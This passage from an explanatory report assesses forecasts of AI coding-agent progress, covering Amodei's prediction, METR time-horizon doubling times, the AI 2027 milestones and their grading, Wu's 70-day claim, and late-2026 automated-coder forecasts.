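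Cognition's 89% for the same month is closer to Amodei's forecast, but both figures are self-reported and both companies sell coding agents. Most software companies have less reason to use agents heavily. His forecast was therefore too early even for the companies most likely to meet it. Still, a rise from a few percent to over 80% in about 15 months is closer to what he predicted than to gradual growth.

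His next remarks have held up better. He said programmers would still have to specify what an application should do, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure. Releases on GitHub have risen only slightly while lines of code have risen hugely, which is what one would expect if this work still takes up people's time. He also expected AI to take over these jobs eventually, but gave no date.

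In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is small for a long-term forecast about AI, but it is much longer than the three to six months he had allowed for his 90% prediction.

### Extending a trend

Amodei's forecast came without a calculation. Many of the more explicit forecasts of 2025 extended METR's time horizons, on the assumption that the horizon grows by the same factor in every equal period:

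horizon after t days = present horizon × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time. To estimate it, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

The estimated doubling time depends on how far back the trend starts. METR's 2025 study, which included models from 2019 onward, gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. METR's January 2026 estimates were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Later estimates, including those from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, are near four months.

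Part of the difference between 131 and 89 days comes from the lack of progress between March 2023 and March 2024, which a line starting in 2023 includes and one starting in 2024 mostly leaves out. The later line is also fitted to fewer models, so a single strong release affects it more.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, and METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days later. A doubling time of 207 days would have predicted 3.2 hours for the newer model, and a doubling time of 89 days would have predicted 14.8 hours. The 89-day trend was much closer, but METR had fitted it to models released during most of that period. A forecaster in early 2025 who assumed a doubling time of four months would have predicted about seven hours, which was also too low.

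The choice matters much more over a longer period. The following projection starts from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6:

| Date | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (measured) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| February 2027 | 41 hours | 206 hours |
| February 2028 | 138 hours | about 3,500 hours |

By February 2028, agents would be able to do tasks that take about three and a half weeks of work if the slower trend held, or about 20 months if the faster one did, assuming a 40-hour week.

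### What the projection leaves out

All these figures are for a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 70 minutes. If both horizons grow at the same rate, an agent needs 3.4 more doublings to reach a given task length at 80% than at 50%, which takes another ten months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

Agents might reach each horizon even later on real work. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, one of METR's sources, are clean, give quick feedback and rarely require several things at once, whereas AI research can involve millions of lines of code. If time horizons at work were always a tenth as long as in tests, for example, every date would be later by a little over three doublings. If the gap widened as tasks got longer, the estimated doubling time would be too short for real work, and the error would grow every year.

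The long projections are also hard to check, because both columns of the table pass METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements before February 2027. A forecaster who extends the line past that limit has to assume that it stays straight, because hardly any tasks that long exist to test it.

### The milestones in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used the trend as part of a detailed scenario about a fictional company that leads the AI industry. It sets out the following steps for coding:

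| Date | Milestone in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents take instructions in workplace chat programs and make substantial changes, but are unreliable |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leading company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, but still does badly on long tasks |
| Late 2026 | AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree |
| January 2027 | AI is almost as good as the top human experts at engineering for AI research |
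| March 2027 | A "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply |

The last step was based on time horizons having doubled every four months since 2024. If that growth kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take a skilled person years. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, with Lifland's at 2030. In July 2025 they corrected the underlying forecast, which moved its median a year and a half later.

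A footnote in the AI 2027 scenario, quoted in the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027*, predicted that coding agents would move towards functioning like Devin and would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, gives the actual best score as 74.5%. The best score had risen 2.5 points from 72%, rather than the predicted 13.

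The forum post gives a more lenient assessment, describing the prediction as nearly right because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. Kanchwala reports 77.2% for the same model. The 82% figure apparently comes from a setting that let the model make several attempts and choose among them.

The scenario's comparison with Devin proved more accurate than its predicted score. AI Futures Project judged that agents had become more autonomous, as predicted, though few people seemed to use them through workplace chat. It also thought agents might have been slightly more reliable than the scenario suggested.

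Across all its numerical predictions, which also cover computing power and company finances, the group estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging groups of related predictions gives 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The grade for time horizons was much better, with the 80% horizon at 104% of the expected pace when compared with a central run of the group's model from April 2025. Compared with the curve the group originally published, which contained an error, the pace was 66%.

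The scenario's curve gets steeper over time but can look much like steady growth early on, so being on schedule at the end of 2025 is weak evidence for the later milestones. METR estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at about four hours. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours by March 2027, the horizon would have to double nine times in 12 months, or once every 41 days. That is more than twice as fast as METR's fastest fit.

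*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August review, raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from the group's decision to stop counting its predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench scores were well behind schedule, and about computing power in late 2025.

### Wu's 70 days

In June 2025, Scott Wu, who had announced Devin the year before, gave a faster rate of improvement. In *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE* (Wu, 2025), he measured an agent by how much work it can do before a person has to step in. He said this amount doubled every seven months in general but every 70 days in code. For code, he put the growth at four to six doublings a year, or 16 to 64 times, and expected the same over the next 12 months.

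The 70-day figure came from a chart of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The conference's written version of Wu's talk points out that this trend relies on estimates of how long the tasks take people who already know the repository. It also notes that METR measures how long a task takes a person and does not record when an agent needs help. Wu had therefore combined a definition suited to everyday use with a number from a benchmark.

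METR's measurements show slower growth. The time horizon grew from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a factor of 3.4. Doubling every 70 days would have multiplied it by six. The GPT-5 figure predates METR's correction, but even if the correction lowered it by the full 20%, the horizon would have grown only by a factor of 4.2.

METR's measurements can't reliably establish whether the best time horizon grew 16-fold over the full year. It was about two hours in mid-2025, so 16-fold growth would bring it to 32 hours, and the measurements become unreliable at 16 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" shows at least eightfold growth, which is what a doubling time of four months would give over a year.

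Wu's own definition gives a less favourable result. If agents could do tasks of an hour or more without help in June 2025, a 16-fold increase would have them doing tasks of at least two working days without help a year later. But more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help.

Wu's account of Devin's history also differs from what users found. He recalled that in the summer of 2024, customers mainly used Devin for repetitive migrations, such as updating thousands of files to a new version of a framework, because they could not trust agents with much else. He said that by the public launch that December, Devin could do a wide range of tasks. Around that time, however, Answer.AI counted three successes in 20 tasks and tuliren one in ten. Wu may have been right about the order in which tasks became possible but too early in dating when agents could do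 them reliably.

### Signs of fast and slow progress in 2026

In 2026, agents supervised by a single engineer ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Ports suit agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, and its tests can catch many mistakes. The Bun port was a much larger version of the migrations that were Devin's first reliable use. Chacon's rewrite of Git had the same advantages, but the tests still missed a serious fault. The 11 days are also a poor measure of how much hands-on time the engineer spent or how much repair the new version needed later.

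In July, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta develops AI, so he had little commercial reason to play down its progress. But agents could have fallen short of his expectations and still improved very fast. For example, an executive who had planned for a doubling every 70 days would be disappointed by one every four months.

Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. This is harder to reconcile with the steep rises in time horizons and the share of code written by AI. The flat results and the steep rises can both be accurate if agents improved mainly at well-defined coding but still could not do the difficult parts of research. If researchers chose which tasks to assign, the success rate could also have stayed flat because they assigned harder tasks as the agents improved.

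### Forecasts as of late 2026

AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

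By then it relied less on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear whether any finite value would. The group prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If they work u times as fast with AI, it assumes that u − 1, the extra speed, grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(u at automation − 1) / (u now − 1)]

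Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed of 20 at automation. The extra speed (speed minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The next table varies only the present speed. The lowest value is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on METR's second trial, and the highest is the average estimate in an Anthropic staff survey from April.

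| Present speed with AI | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 2 times | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |

Disagreement about how much AI helps today therefore moves the date by about two and a half years. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so there is reason to be cautious about the highest starting value. The doubling time also comes largely from staff surveys. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that the growth would still be visible if staff exaggerated by a constant degree, but the degree may have changed as they became more enthusiastic.

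Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue, gave him almost the same date. He chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group says it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Brendan, the newest of its three forecasters, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or new regulation would delay the dates.
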